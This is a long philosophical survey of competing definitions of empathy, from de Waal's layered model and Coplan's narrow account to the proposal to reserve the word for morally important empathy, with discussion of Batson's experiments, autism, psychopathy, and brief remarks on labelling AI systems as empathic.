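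Preston and de Waal weakened the claim that empathy depends on the core in 2002. They held that every form of empathy involves some contagion, if only in the observer's representations. But they also accepted that someone can be accurate or helpful "without state matching through purely cognitive processes", and they suggested that we may need learned associations to understand people very different from ourselves. De Waal later remarked that perspective-taking is hardly empathy without emotional engagement. This excludes such cases by definition, so nobody can offer them as examples of empathy without feeling. The interesting claim is that this kind of understanding, whatever we call it, needs the core.

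De Waal and Preston took up that claim in 2017. They agreed that researchers can separate emotional from cognitive empathy in an observer's brain, but argued that every form requires some initial access to the observer's own representations of the other's state. In contagion, perceiving the other activates these representations, while in cognitive forms the observer reaches them by thinking. This access provides the content for later processing, even if the observer doesn't experience the shared state, or shares it incompletely or inaccurately. So Ana could recognize Ben's despair while feeling nothing, and still be drawing on her own experience of despair.

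This is more defensible than the claim that she must catch his feeling, and researchers can test it by studying patients who have never felt pain. It is also much weaker, because people presumably use the same access when they are cruel. George Ainslie and John Monterosso, in another commentary on the 2002 paper, pointed out that appreciating someone's distress is the whole point of sadism and of everyday gloating. If a gloating colleague draws on his own memories of misery to savour Ben's, he has what all forms of empathy are supposed to share, but he isn't empathizing.

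Some researchers keep the perception-action mechanism but reject the fixed order of layers. *Animal empathy reconsidered* accepts the evidence that such a mechanism evolved, but objects to the strictly linear sequence of abilities and proposes five dimensions instead. In *Primate empathy*, Yamamoto (2017) uses three factors and their combinations. These schemes can describe an animal or person that is strong in one respect and weak in another, which is hard to do with nested layers.

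Even if the core turns out to be necessary for everything around it, de Waal still needs a reason to call it empathy when it occurs alone. Flour is necessary for bread, but flour alone isn't bread. His reason is that a broad name draws attention to the continuity between newborns and adults, and between other animals and humans. That is a practical advantage, but the term "perception-action mechanism" would have most of that advantage without suggesting that someone who has caught a bad mood has begun to understand or care about anyone.

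## Coplan's case for a narrow usage

Amy Coplan objects to the Russian doll picture because it encourages people to confuse catching someone's mood with understanding them. In *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011), she complains that researchers have responded to the muddle over empathy by broadening its definition, when narrowing it would have helped them more.

### The argument

Her argument runs roughly like this:

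1. The processes that people call empathy differ in their causes, their effects, what they feel like and what happens in the brain.
2. When one word covers all of them, researchers confuse them.
3. Separate labels for subtypes don't solve the problem, because researchers use those labels inconsistently too.
4. Only one of the processes gives us an understanding of another person from the "inside".
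5. So we should call only that process empathy.

Coplan supports the claim about differences by comparing three processes: emotional contagion, self-oriented perspective-taking (which she calls "pseudo-empathy") and "empathy proper", which involves other-oriented perspective-taking. She uses neuroscience findings to argue that automatic processes like contagion work differently from empathy proper and play no part in it. There is also some evidence that the two sorts of perspective-taking differ. Harrelson (2020), in *Intention and empathy*, describes an experiment in which Batson and his colleagues asked some people to imagine how another person felt and others to imagine how they themselves would feel, and the two groups responded differently. Harrelson doubts that this helps Coplan much, partly because one group was thinking about a real event and the other about a hypothetical one.

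Reiljan rejects Coplan's conclusion but agrees that broad definitions cause confusion. De Waal wrote that it is awful to watch others in pain, and that this is "the whole point of empathy". He might mean that we catch their pain, that their pain upsets us, or that we feel sorry for them, and it is hard to agree or disagree with him without knowing which. Reiljan also mentions a 2009 study in which Barraza and Zak linked oxytocin to empathy. They didn't clearly define empathy, so readers can't easily tell what oxytocin was linked to.

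An obvious remedy is to say "affective empathy" or "cognitive empathy" instead. Coplan replies that some researchers count automatic contagion as emotional empathy, while others use the term only for feelings that depend on thought. This is true, but it is odd support for her proposal, because researchers who can't agree on how to use "emotional empathy" seem even less likely to agree on "empathy", which has more meanings. Reiljan blames the inconsistency on how researchers work and thinks they could correct it with more careful definitions.

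Coplan's case depends mainly on the claim about understanding from the inside, because it is the only premise that favours one process over the others. Coplan thinks that self-oriented perspective-taking gives us this understanding only when we are very like the other person, or when almost everyone would react to the situation in the same way. If Ben shuts his hand in a car door, Ana can understand his pain by imagining her own hand in it. But if he loses his job, imagining the loss of her own could mislead her, because she might be glad to lose it when he isn't.

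In *The Indispensability of Empathy*, Vanderhoek (2016) defends a definition much like Coplan's and explains in more detail what understanding from the inside might add. Suppose a friend is angry and you imagine being in her circumstances, with her beliefs, values and expectations. You may notice some detail you had overlooked, see it as offensive, and feel an echo of her anger. You then understand what she is angry about and why her anger is reasonable. If you had only caught her anger, you would feel angry too, but you might have no idea what she was angry about.

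### The three conditions

On Coplan's account, Ana empathizes with Ben only if she meets three conditions. She must imagine how Ben experiences the dismissal, given what he is like (other-oriented perspective-taking). She must come to feel the same type of emotion he feels (affective matching). And she must keep track of which feelings are his and which are hers (self-other differentiation).

If she felt his dismay without imagining anything, her feeling might be mere contagion. If she imagined his position but felt nothing, she might know that he was dismayed without knowing what his dismay was like. If she lost track of whose dismay it was, she might start attending to her own. Coplan thinks this last problem is common in self-oriented perspective-taking, where I imagine myself in your situation and may become so upset that I concentrate on relieving my own pain. When I imagine the situation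 as yours, I suppress my own perspective, which makes it easier to represent the distress as yours.

Coplan's shorter definition describes empathy as a complex, imaginative process in which an observer simulates another person's "situated psychological states" while keeping self and other clearly apart. It does not mention matching, and Harrelson says he does not know where she stands on it. But in *Understanding Empathy*, a chapter from the same year, she explains that "complex" means both cognitive and affective, and that simulating another person's experiences means replicating or reconstructing them. It is hard to see how Ana could replicate Ben's dismay without feeling something of the same type, so Reiljan is probably right to treat matching as a condition.

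None of these conditions requires Ana to want what is good for Ben. A swindler could imagine Ben's dismay accurately, feel it, remember that it was Ben's, and use what he had learned to sell Ben a worthless retraining course. He would still have empathized with Ben in Coplan's sense. Coplan chooses her process for the knowledge it gives us, which distinguishes her view from the moral restriction.

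Coplan also gives what she calls normative reasons for keeping the three processes apart. People who mistake pseudo-empathy for empathy think they understand others when they don't, and so they treat them badly. But the harm comes from misunderstanding other people. Her definition is meant to make us more careful about claiming to understand someone, and we would treat people better as a result.

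Bollen (2023), in *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy*, also defends a single definition, but she starts from the fact that people use "empathetic" as praise. She defines empathy as attending appropriately to the similarities and differences between one's own experiences and another person's. Like Coplan, she thinks it is a mistake to project our own experiences onto others. She thinks it is also a mistake to exaggerate how different someone is, as she believes many people do with autistic people. Coplan's warnings are mostly about the first mistake, so someone who followed them might decide too quickly that she couldn't understand another person.

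### Other narrow definitions

Coplan was not the first to define empathy narrowly. In 2006, Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer proposed that one person empathizes with another if and only if:

1. she is in an affective state;
2. that state is isomorphic to (has the same form as) the other person's affective state;
3. observing or imagining the other person's state brought it about;
4. she knows that the other person is the source of her own state.

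According to Reiljan, the philosopher Nancy Snow had proposed three conditions for empathy in 2000. Ana empathizes with Ben's grief only if Ben feels grief, Ana feels grief because he does, and she knows or understands that he feels it. Harrelson adds that Ana's grief must have the same object as Ben's. If you tell me you are sad because your wife is in hospital, and this makes me sad about having a paper rejected, I haven't empathized with you, even though your sadness caused mine.

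The three definitions give the same result in many cases. They all exclude the case in which Ana catches Ben's mood without noticing that he is sad, and blames a bad night's sleep. They also exclude working out what he feels without feeling anything. If Ana knew that Ben was sad but blamed her sadness on her sleep, she would meet Snow's conditions as Reiljan reports them, but not de Vignemont and Singer's, which require her to know the source of her feeling. The definitions also differ on whether someone who catches a feeling and knows its source, but imagines nothing, is empathizing.

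Suppose Ben's father has died and Ana goes to see him. Ben talks quietly and often stops mid-sentence. Within a few minutes Ana is grieving too. She knows that Ben is grieving and that her own feeling came from him, but she doesn't try to imagine what the death is like for him. De Vignemont and Singer would say she is empathizing, because observing Ben is enough for their third condition. Coplan would say she isn't, because she hasn't taken Ben's perspective. Ana qualifies on Reiljan's version of Snow's definition. On Harrelson's version, it depends on whether she is grieving over his father's death or has only become miserable in Ben's company.

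Coplan would probably say that Ana now has a feeling like Ben's but does not understand his grief. Perhaps Ben had quarrelled with his father and not spoken to him for two years, and much of what he feels is guilt. Ana could catch his misery and miss the guilt. This is a good reason to distinguish catching grief from understanding it, but a less convincing reason to insist that empathy requires imagination. Ana is unlikely to imagine Ben's guilt if nobody has told her about the quarrel, and if Ben tells her, she may understand at once without deliberately taking his perspective.

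De Vignemont and Singer's definition might suit someone explaining how people come to share feelings, and Coplan's might suit someone explaining how people come to understand them. Reiljan objects that Coplan doesn't make this comparison. Coplan argues against broad definitions but doesn't address the other narrow ones or show that what they describe isn't properly called empathy.

### Is the dispute only about words?

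In *Defining Empathy* (2011), a reply to Coplan, the philosopher Christian Miller asks whether we need to distinguish the three processes as she suggests, how we should do so, and whether she has done so correctly. According to Reiljan, he also worries that the disagreement may be merely verbal. Coplan doesn't count contagion or self-oriented perspective-taking as empathy, while her opponents say that all three processes are kinds of empathy. Both sides could still agree about everything that happens in Ana's mind and brain.

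Reiljan thinks it is unfair to Coplan to call her case merely verbal. If the processes have nothing essential in common, a researcher who treats them as instances of one thing has made a mistake about the mind. He might, for example, study how people catch moods and draw conclusions about how they understand each other. So Coplan's claim that the processes differ is not just about words. But her conclusion that "empathy" should be used narrowly is still verbal, because someone could accept all the differences and call each process a kind of empathy.

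Reiljan suggests that Coplan is offering an explicative definition, an idea that comes from Rudolf Carnap. An explicative definition keeps some of a word's existing uses and changes others, in the hope of giving people something better to mean by it, whereas a stipulative definition simply lays down a meaning. Coplan can't be giving a nominal definition, which reports how people use a word, because people use "empathy" in too many ways, and she admits that they often mean self-oriented perspective-taking. She can't be giving a real definition, such as a chemist's account of what water is made of, if there is no single natural kind for the word to refer to. So her definition can be more or less useful than the alternatives, but it can't be true or false in the way that a chemist's can.

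One reason to doubt the usefulness of Coplan's definition is that there were already too many. Coplan complains that papers on empathy routinely call the concept slippery and then stipulate a meaning. Reiljan objects that one more definition can hardly change this habit, and that other researchers have no reason to adopt Coplan's, even if they share her wish for clear distinctions. Coplan could reply that she has argued for her definition, which most of those papers don't do for theirs. But Reiljan's pessimism looks justified so far. In 2020 Harrelson compared eleven accounts of empathy and then added a twelfth, and Bollen offered another in 2023.

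Reiljan's more serious objection is that the differences between the processes don't favour the narrow view. Someone who accepts these differences could equally well adopt the kinds view or stop using the word. Reiljan thinks that dropping the word would even be the more natural response, and that Coplan doesn't consider this option. Reiljan says we normally find a thing and then look for a name for it, whereas empathy researchers have a name and are looking for a thing. The philosopher John Michael similarly argues that definitions of "shared emotion" seem to conflict only because people assume that the term must refer to a single natural kind.

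Coplan would presumably answer that only one of the processes gives us understanding from the inside. That makes the process important, but it doesn't show that the name should be reserved for it. To show that, she also needs to establish that sharing the name leads to confusion and that only a narrow definition will prevent it. A defender of the kinds view would say that careful labels prevent it too. Neither side has shown that researchers who follow its advice make fewer mistakes.

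### How close must the match be?

Ana can choose to imagine how Ben feels, but she doesn't control whether her feeling matches his. Suppose she knows him well, imagines his position carefully and feels dismay. Unknown to her, Ben accepted a better job the day before and is delighted. On Coplan's account, Ana has not empathized with him. This follows from the idea that empathy is a way of understanding people, though it may sound harsh. Similarly, we don't say that someone knew something if she reasoned well but was wrong.

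It is harder to say what counts as a match. If Ana has to feel exactly what Ben feels, almost nobody ever empathizes with anyone. Reiljan points out that we can empathize with a depressed friend without knowing precisely what form her depression takes. If the feelings need only be similar, we have to ask how similar. Happiness might match euphoria, since both are pleasant and closely related. But a woman in deep grief may not feel understood if her best friend is only mildly sad about it, although both are sad. The same mild sadness from a distant acquaintance might strike her as very empathetic.

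Reiljan answers with interactional empathy, which depends on whether the grieving woman feels understood. This deals well with the friend and the acquaintance, but it raises other problems. We could not empathize in this sense with someone who doesn't know that we are there. A person might also feel understood by a friend who has no idea what she is going through. Reiljan already requires a sincere effort to understand, and she suggests also requiring that the woman be right about what her friend feels. Even then, the woman could feel understood, and be right that her friend was sad for her, when the friend had badly misjudged what the loss meant to her, and Coplan would not call that understanding.

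Coplan accepts that empathy is very difficult. She wants people to recognize that they are sometimes incapable of it, so she can't object if her definition implies that it is uncommon. Reiljan replies that Coplan also wants empathy to play an important role in building relationships, and that something so rare could not play it.

 

If empathy comes in degrees, a rough match can give Ana some understanding of Ben, and a closer match can give her more. Ordinary relationships might then depend mostly on rough matches.

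Peter Goldie, who once held a view very like Coplan's, came to think that this sort of empathy is impossible. He argued that people help to decide what their mental states are, and commit themselves to them. If Ben hasn't yet decided whether to forgive his manager, Ana can't settle the question for him by imagining being Ben. This seems to limit how much of Ben's mind she can reconstruct, but it doesn't prevent her from imagining his dismay, which he didn't choose.

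Reiljan also questions why the method should matter if the result is good. She borrows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's example that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. If a friend who is very like you imagines herself in your place, feels as you do, and makes you feel understood, it would be strange to tell her that she had failed to empathize. Coplan could reply that your friend was lucky, and that she couldn't tell by self-oriented perspective-taking alone whether you were alike in the ways that mattered. That is a good reason to recommend the more reliable method, but a weaker one for denying that self-oriented perspective-taking ever produces empathy.

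### Empathy without matching

Harrelson argues that in some important cases of empathy, the two people's feelings don't match. For example, a parent may be nervous about her child's first day at school because she knows how hard school can be, while the child, who doesn't know this, is unconcerned. Harrelson calls this "surrogate" empathy. Like Hoffman, he thinks the parent's feeling needs to suit the child's situation but need not match the child's feeling.

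Coplan could reply that the parent is concerned for her child but isn't empathizing with him. Harrelson expects this reply, and answers that we empathize with people, not just with what they feel at the moment. But if empathy is supposed to tell us what another person's experience is like, the parent's nervousness doesn't help, because it would mislead her if she took it as a guide to how her child felt. So the example counts against Coplan's view only if we already reject her reason for caring about empathy.

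Harrelson's other example is closer to Coplan's concerns. A student of colour tells her class that she was disinvited from a party because her classmate's parents did not want African American people in their house. Her instructor, a middle-aged white man, tries to empathize. Harrelson thinks he can do so if he knows enough about racism and about the student, and if he keeps facts about himself out of what he imagines, and that his experience need not match hers. Coplan could accept most of this, since she also wants him to imagine the student's position and not his own. She would add that he must feel the same type of emotion as the student felt, such as humiliation. The example doesn't show that he could fully understand the student without feeling it.

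Harrelson has a separate worry about self-other differentiation. If the instructor has to think "this experience is the student's and not mine" while he is having the experience, he seems to contradict himself. Harrelson compares empathy to acting. When an actor says "I" on stage, he means the character, and he doesn't need to keep reminding himself that he is someone else. Similarly, the instructor can think "I" and mean the student, as long as he doesn't mix up the facts about them. This is a reasonable way to understand differentiation, and Coplan could probably adopt it. She needs the instructor to keep track of whose experience it is, and he can do that without constantly thinking about it.

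Zahavi thinks we can see directly what someone feels, and he rejects both matching and imagination. He doesn't claim that his is the one right account of empathy, and he doubts that it makes much sense to ask what empathy really is. In his example, we see a woman's happiness when she smiles at her husband. Coplan could agree and still deny that we know what it is like for her. The example shows that we can recognize what people feel without the process Coplan describes. It may also show that we can understand them from the inside, but that depends on what "inside" means. Coplan should make that clearer, since her definition relies so heavily on the phrase.

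### A middle course

The philosopher Joel Smith agrees with Coplan that empathy is one thing and that it gives us a special sort of knowledge, but he doesn't think it has to involve any particular process. He thinks only empathy lets us know how another person's emotion feels. If Anita had never felt fear or anything like it, she could know every other fact about fear and still not know how Betty's fear feels. Empathy can also make us more helpful and help us predict what others will do, but so can other things. People become more helpful when someone puts them in a good mood. And if Anita catches Betty's fear, she may expect Betty to run away, but she could also have learned that Betty was likely to run by asking her.

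On his definition, Anita empathizes with Betty's fear if and only if:

1. she is consciously aware that Betty is afraid;
2. she is consciously aware of what being afraid feels like;
3. on the basis of these two things, she is consciously aware of how Betty feels.

Anita might meet the first condition by seeing Betty's face, imagining her situation, or hearing it from Betty. To meet the second, she must have felt fear or something sufficiently like it, but she needn't feel it now. A mother whose son was bullied last year can hear that another woman's son is being bullied, remember how it felt, and empathize with her while feeling cheerful. Neither Coplan nor de Vignemont and Singer would call this empathy, because the two women's present feelings don't match. Ana's visit to Ben also counts as empathy for Smith, provided she is aware that Ben has the feeling she caught from him.

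Smith's view is narrow because he doesn't count contagion or perspective-taking as empathy in themselves, but broad because he thinks either can lead to it. He accepts that empathy is therefore probably not a natural kind. Singer and her colleagues found in 2006 that brain areas associated with sharing pain responded less in men when the person in pain had treated others unfairly. For Smith, this finding applies to one way of arriving at empathy, but not to the case of a woman who learns of a friend's trouble from a letter and remembers having been through the same thing.

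If Smith is right, Coplan's process is not the only one that can tell us what another person's experience is like. Coplan might answer that the mother knows only how she herself felt, and that assuming the other woman feels the same is the mistake that makes pseudo-empathy unreliable. Smith allows that a match can be more or less exact, and that the closer the match, the more we know about how someone feels. Coplan could then say that other-oriented perspective-taking usually gets us closest. That may well be true when we know a lot about the other person, but it is a weaker claim than saying that only this process can tell us what someone's experience is like.

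## The case for reserving the word for the morally important kind

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the man offering to retrain him is very empathetic. Ben will probably take this as a recommendation. But if the man is the swindler with the worthless course, who meets all three of Coplan's conditions, Ben will feel that Ana misled him. Under the moral restriction, she shouldn't have used the word, because the man lacks what people rely on when they hear it.

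### The argument

The case for the moral restriction runs roughly like this:

1. To call an agent empathic is to praise it and to invite people to trust it.
2. Only some of the phenomena that people call empathy deserve the praise and the trust.
3. In most people these phenomena usually occur together, but in an animal or a machine one may occur without the others.
4. So we should call an agent empathic only if it has the kind of empathy that deserves praise and trust.

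The point about animals and machines explains why the word might cause more trouble now than it used to. A neighbour who reads your moods well probably also cares a little about how you are, so calling her empathic for that skill is unlikely to mislead you. We can't assume that a program cares because it detects sadness in a voice, so calling it empathic could mislead you.

Even Prinz (2011), who argues in *Against Empathy* that empathy is mostly bad for morality, agrees that the concept "connotes praise". Bollen notes that calling someone unempathetic is usually an insult. As for trust, Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, warn that people can make poor choices or suffer emotionally if they think an AI system has one sort of empathy when it has another. According to the AI Now Institute, Ovetta Sampson of Microsoft Research has a similar worry about "false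 empathy" in technology.

Several authors hold that only some of the phenomena called empathy matter morally, but they disagree about which. Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, chooses affective empathy, while Bollen chooses a virtue she describes herself. Schaich Borg and Read's work supports the claim about machines, since developers can build one ability associated with empathy and leave out the rest. The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* compares such systems to psychopaths.

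Bollen comes closest to making the whole argument, but she makes it about autistic people, not animals or machines. She thinks researchers have defined and tested empathy in ways that favour the habits of the majority. Because calling someone empathetic is praise, the public takes this research to mean that autistic people are morally worse than others. In principle, either researchers could fix this by defining empathy as something that deserves the praise, or everyone else could by no longer treating "empathetic" as a compliment. She prefers to change the research because the harm is urgent.

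Another option is to say exactly which abilities an agent has. Schaich Borg and Read recommend this for AI systems, and suggest something like the nutrition labels on food. They accept most of the reasons for the moral restriction but don't want to reserve "empathic" for one kind, because different uses call for different abilities. A defender of the restriction could answer that few people read labels, and that most customers will remember an advertisement that calls a product empathic.

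### Affective empathy

Someone who adopts the restriction still has to say which kind of empathy the word should refer to. She could choose a psychological state, such as sharing a feeling, and argue that it matters morally, or she could include a moral standard in the definition.

Aaltola's candidate is affective empathy, a psychological state. She argues that moral agency has several tiers, with affective empathy as the baseline. Her main evidence is that psychopaths can reason but cannot share others' feelings, and are not moral agents. *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, a Finnish review of her book *Varieties of Empathy*, describes her model as a set of rings. Affective empathy is at the centre, rationality and the other forms of empathy surround it, and a reflective empathy that draws on all of these is outermost. The model resembles de Waal's doll, but its rings represent what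 a moral agent needs, not the order in which abilities evolved. Aaltola also calls the outer forms empathy, so anyone who used her account to restrict the word to the morally important kind would be going further than she does.

Affective empathy, or sharing another person's feelings, seems to deserve praise mainly when it leads to concern. If Ben's misery makes Ana miserable, it matters to her in a way it doesn't to someone who has merely noticed it. But she might deal with her misery by leaving the room, and the swindler shares Ben's dismay too.

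### Empathic concern

Batson tested whether people who feel empathic concern want the other person to be better off, or only want to stop feeling bad themselves. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that concern produces a desire to help the other person for her own sake. In this research he often called concern "empathy". In a passage reproduced in *More on Jesse Prinz*, Prinz suggests that "concern" would be a better name.

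In 1981 Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine on what they thought was live television. Elaine was supposedly taking part in a study of work under stress, and seemed to find the electric shocks very painful. The experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students expected to watch the remaining shocks if they refused, while others were free to leave. Some had also read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which the experimenters expected to make them more concerned for her. The rest had read that she was very different from them.

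A student who only wants to relieve her own distress should prefer leaving to being shocked. Most students who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved this way. Only 18% offered to take her place if they could leave, compared with 64% if they had to keep watching. Among students who thought Elaine was like them, 91% offered even when they could leave, and 82% when they couldn't.

Each of the four groups had only eleven students, and similarity might have increased helping in some other way. In a second experiment, the team gave students a placebo and led some to blame it for their feelings of concern and others for their distress. The pattern of helping was much the same. The students might still have helped to avoid feeling guilty about leaving, which Batson tried to rule out in later work.

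If Batson is right, concern may well be what people want in an empathetic friend. The students who felt this concern chose to help even when they could easily have walked away. Ben shouldn't trust the swindler because the swindler doesn't feel it.

But someone can feel concern for another person without understanding them. In one of Bollen's examples, Frieda hears Jamie's favourite song on the radio and turns up the volume to please him. The noise hurts Jamie, so he runs out and slams the door. Frieda is irritated, because she would have been delighted if he had done the same for her. She meant well, but few people would call her response to Jamie empathetic.

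### Bollen's virtue

For Bollen, empathy is the virtue of "appropriately attending to experiential differences and similarities", and it lies between two opposite errors.

*Proximism* means disregarding the differences between another person's experience and one's own. It has two forms. In ego-projectionism, people assume that someone else experiences what they would, as Frieda does. Ana would make the same mistake if she congratulated Ben on getting out. In experiential appropriation, people take another's experience as their own. Ana would do this if she were so upset by Ben's dismissal that he had to spend the evening comforting her.

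*Distantism* is disregarding the similarities. At its worst it means failing to see someone as human, but it can also mean reducing a person to a diagnosis. The manager would show a mild form of it if he thought people in Ben's line of work don't take these things to heart.

Some projection is necessary, because we can't ask everyone about everything, and we can safely assume that hitting someone will hurt them. Some distance is necessary too, because we never know everything about another person's experience. Bollen concludes that nobody can be flawlessly empathetic. She compares the virtue to a chemical buffer, a solution whose acidity stays stable when someone adds acid. An empathetic person keeps her balance even when she meets someone so unlike her that she is strongly tempted to project too much or keep too much distance.

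Bollen requires an empathizer to have some sense of their own experience, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare with the other person's. This would rule out a machine that had no experiences, however accurate it was. She doesn't require any particular feeling, effort or way of finding out what another person experiences. She doesn't require helping or approval either, and thinks someone could empathize with a serial killer without condoning what he does.

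The difficulty is in the word "appropriately". If it means accurately, the swindler may qualify, since he knows how Ben's experience differs from his own. If it means respectfully, he doesn't qualify. Bollen probably intends this second meaning, because she says empathy respects another person's dignity. But then his lack of respect is what excludes him, and we need an account of what respect requires.

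If the aim is to stop the word from misleading people like Ben, concern is the most promising of these candidates. But Frieda's case suggests that concern isn't enough without some understanding of the other person. So perhaps the morally important kind is concern combined with enough understanding to act on it well.

### Psychopathy and autism

Philosophers have tried to find out which kind of empathy morality needs by studying people who seem to lack one kind, which can have serious consequences for those people. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) contests an argument that it attributes to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*, among other works. The argument is that autistic people are deficient as moral agents because they have an empathy deficit and empathy is a necessary part of moral agency.

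Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, rejects the claim that empathy is necessary. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out her reasoning before criticizing it:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. But autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.

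Kennett thinks the real difference is that autistic people have "reverence for reason". She takes this idea from Kant, who held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. The philosopher Driver quotes her as saying that autistic people can see that others' interests are "reason-giving in the same way as one's own", though they may find it hard to tell what those interests are. On her view, empathy helps people gather evidence about others' interests, but someone who cares about doing the right thing can get that evidence in other ways.

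One of Kennett's examples comes from the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who once met a man sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the man was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what. Eventually Sinclair realized that the man needed someone to touch him. Kennett thinks Sinclair was guided by a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

Bollard replies that Kennett conflates affective and cognitive empathy. Kennett defines empathy as imagining another's perspective "with resulting emotional contagion", so anyone who is bad at the imagining seems bound to lack the feeling too. Bollard argues that autistic people and psychopaths lack different kinds of empathy. She cites evidence that autistic people often struggle to work out what others feel but respond once they know, while psychopaths work it out easily and are unmoved. If she is right, affective empathy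 might explain the moral difference between the two groups after all.

She also doubts that Sinclair's story is about duty. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or simply to comfort the man. Only the first motive is reverence for reason. This criticism is fair, but Bollard then says that the man's distress affected Sinclair emotionally. In the passage that she and Kennett discuss, Sinclair describes recognizing the distress and wanting to know what to do about it, but doesn't mention any feeling.

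Bollard accepts that reverence for reason is necessary for moral agency, and argues that affective empathy supports it. Kant himself thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassionate feelings, and so should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare ourselves pain. According to Bollard, this is because people can't do their duty to someone in distress unless they notice the distress, and affective empathy helps them notice it.

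This can't be the whole explanation of psychopathy, though. By Bollard's own account, a psychopath knows that his victim is afraid but doesn't see that her fear is a reason to stop. So affective empathy would have to make her fear matter to him, not just inform him of it.

Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether sharing feelings or caring about people is what matters, because Bollard counts both as affective empathy. In one of her examples, Pete, a seventeen-year-old psychopath, refused to fetch some things from the shops for his mother, who was ill and in obvious pain. He apparently neither shared her pain nor cared about it. The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to empathy. Prinz points out that psychopaths feel unusually little fear and sadness of any kind. According to Driver, the philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that autistic people's moral agency rests on other feelings,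 such as a strong desire for order.

Bollen gives another reason to question the claim that autistic people lack empathy. Part of the evidence offered for the validity of the Empathy Quotient, a popular questionnaire, was that autistic people scored lower on it. It is therefore circular for researchers to use it now to show that autistic people have less empathy. Bollen also says that non-autistic people have just as much trouble empathizing with autistic people, but others tend to excuse them because they are the majority.

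If "empathy" refers only to the morally important kind, then anyone who says that a person lacks empathy is criticizing that person's character. Restricting the word this way may protect people from misplaced trust, but it also makes it more harmful to say mistakenly that someone lacks empathy.

### Does morality need any of them?

Prinz uses "empathy" to mean feeling an emotion that we take someone else to have, and he thinks it is not necessary for moral judgment. He holds that moral judgments consist of emotions, but that the important ones are those such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration.

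If you rob someone and I empathize with her, I may feel vulnerable and despairing. But when I judge that you did wrong, I feel angry at you. The victim may be angry too, but I can be angry on behalf of someone who hasn't noticed that a pickpocket has taken her purse. We also condemn many things without empathizing with anyone. If you steal from me, I don't need to empathize with myself to be outraged, and I can disapprove of tax evasion without imagining anybody's suffering.

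Prinz also argues that a child does not need empathy to learn right from wrong. When adults punish a child for hurting someone, she may feel afraid, sad or ashamed, and she may copy their outrage the next time she sees someone do the same. These reactions could teach her to feel bad about causing harm even if she never thinks about the victim. A psychopath, who feels little fear or sadness, would learn less this way.

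These arguments work well against the claim that every moral judgment depends on a shared feeling. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) objects that there is more to morality than judgment. A robot could be taught to apply moral principles and act on the results, but to the robot they would be just another program. A competent moral agent also feels bound by other people's demands and spontaneously prefers their good, and the paper sees a role for empathy here. Prinz could reply that the robot needs anger and guilt, not empathy. But a robot that felt angry at wrongdoers and guilty about its own faults might still not care much about anyone. It is also an open question whether children need empathy to develop morality. *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that empathy may turn out to be necessary for at least some forms of it.

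Reserving the word "empathy" for the morally important kind doesn't require empathy to be necessary for morality. Generosity deserves praise even though people can judge that tax evasion is wrong without being generous. *Empathy and moral motivation* accepts that responding to other people's joys and sufferings will not make anyone keep kosher, but holds that other people's interests justify a central part of morality, including kindness, loyalty and the rules against harming people. A kind of empathy that helped people with that part would be important enough to deserve the name. However, if Prinz is right, a machine or a person without empathy might still behave well, so defenders of the restriction shouldn't take "not empathic" to mean "not moral".

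### Bloom's alternative

Bloom uses "empathy" to mean shared feeling, and he thinks it makes us worse at helping because it draws our attention to whoever is nearby, appealing or like us, and away from larger numbers of people we can't picture. He recommends compassion without shared feeling, guided by reason. Peterson (2017) describes Bloom and Prinz as arguing that people must resist the pull of empathy to act on moral principles.

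If Bloom is right, affective empathy is a bad candidate for the morally important kind. Defenders of the moral restriction could accept this and keep the restriction by reserving "empathy" for concern instead. They would then use the word for roughly the state that Bloom recommends, while he uses it for the one he warns against. Even so, they could agree with him completely about how people should treat each other.

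But concern can bias people too. In a 1995 experiment, Batson and his colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective. People often cite this as evidence against empathy in Bloom's sense, but Batson and his colleagues defined empathy as an "other-oriented emotional response", meaning concern. The students were probably unfair because they cared about Sheri, whether or not they also shared her feelings. Bloom could say that this is why compassion needs reason to guide it, but one could defend shared feeling in a similar way.

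Bollen and Peterson respond to the critics by treating empathy as a virtue. Bollen argues that experiments on bias show the limits of the average person's empathy, not of empathy itself. This makes sense for a virtue, since we would not conclude that honesty is unreliable if psychologists found that most people lie when it suits them. But Bloom is asking about shared feeling as people experience it. A nurse deciding whether to let herself feel her patients' pain gets no help from a definition that excludes the cases where doing so would mislead her.

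### Good by definition

If "empathy" means the morally good kind, then "empathy is good" is true by definition. People have argued for centuries about whether sharing others' feelings makes us better, and it would be absurd to settle the question by redefining a word.

A defender of the restriction can reply that we could still ask the same question in other words. Murder is wrong by definition, but we can still ask whether a particular killing was murder, and what leads people to commit it. Similarly, we could ask whether sharing someone's pain tends to produce empathy in the restricted sense. Prinz himself calls empathy a *thick* concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "stealing" does. If he is right, people already use the word partly as a moral term, and the restriction would make that use explicit.

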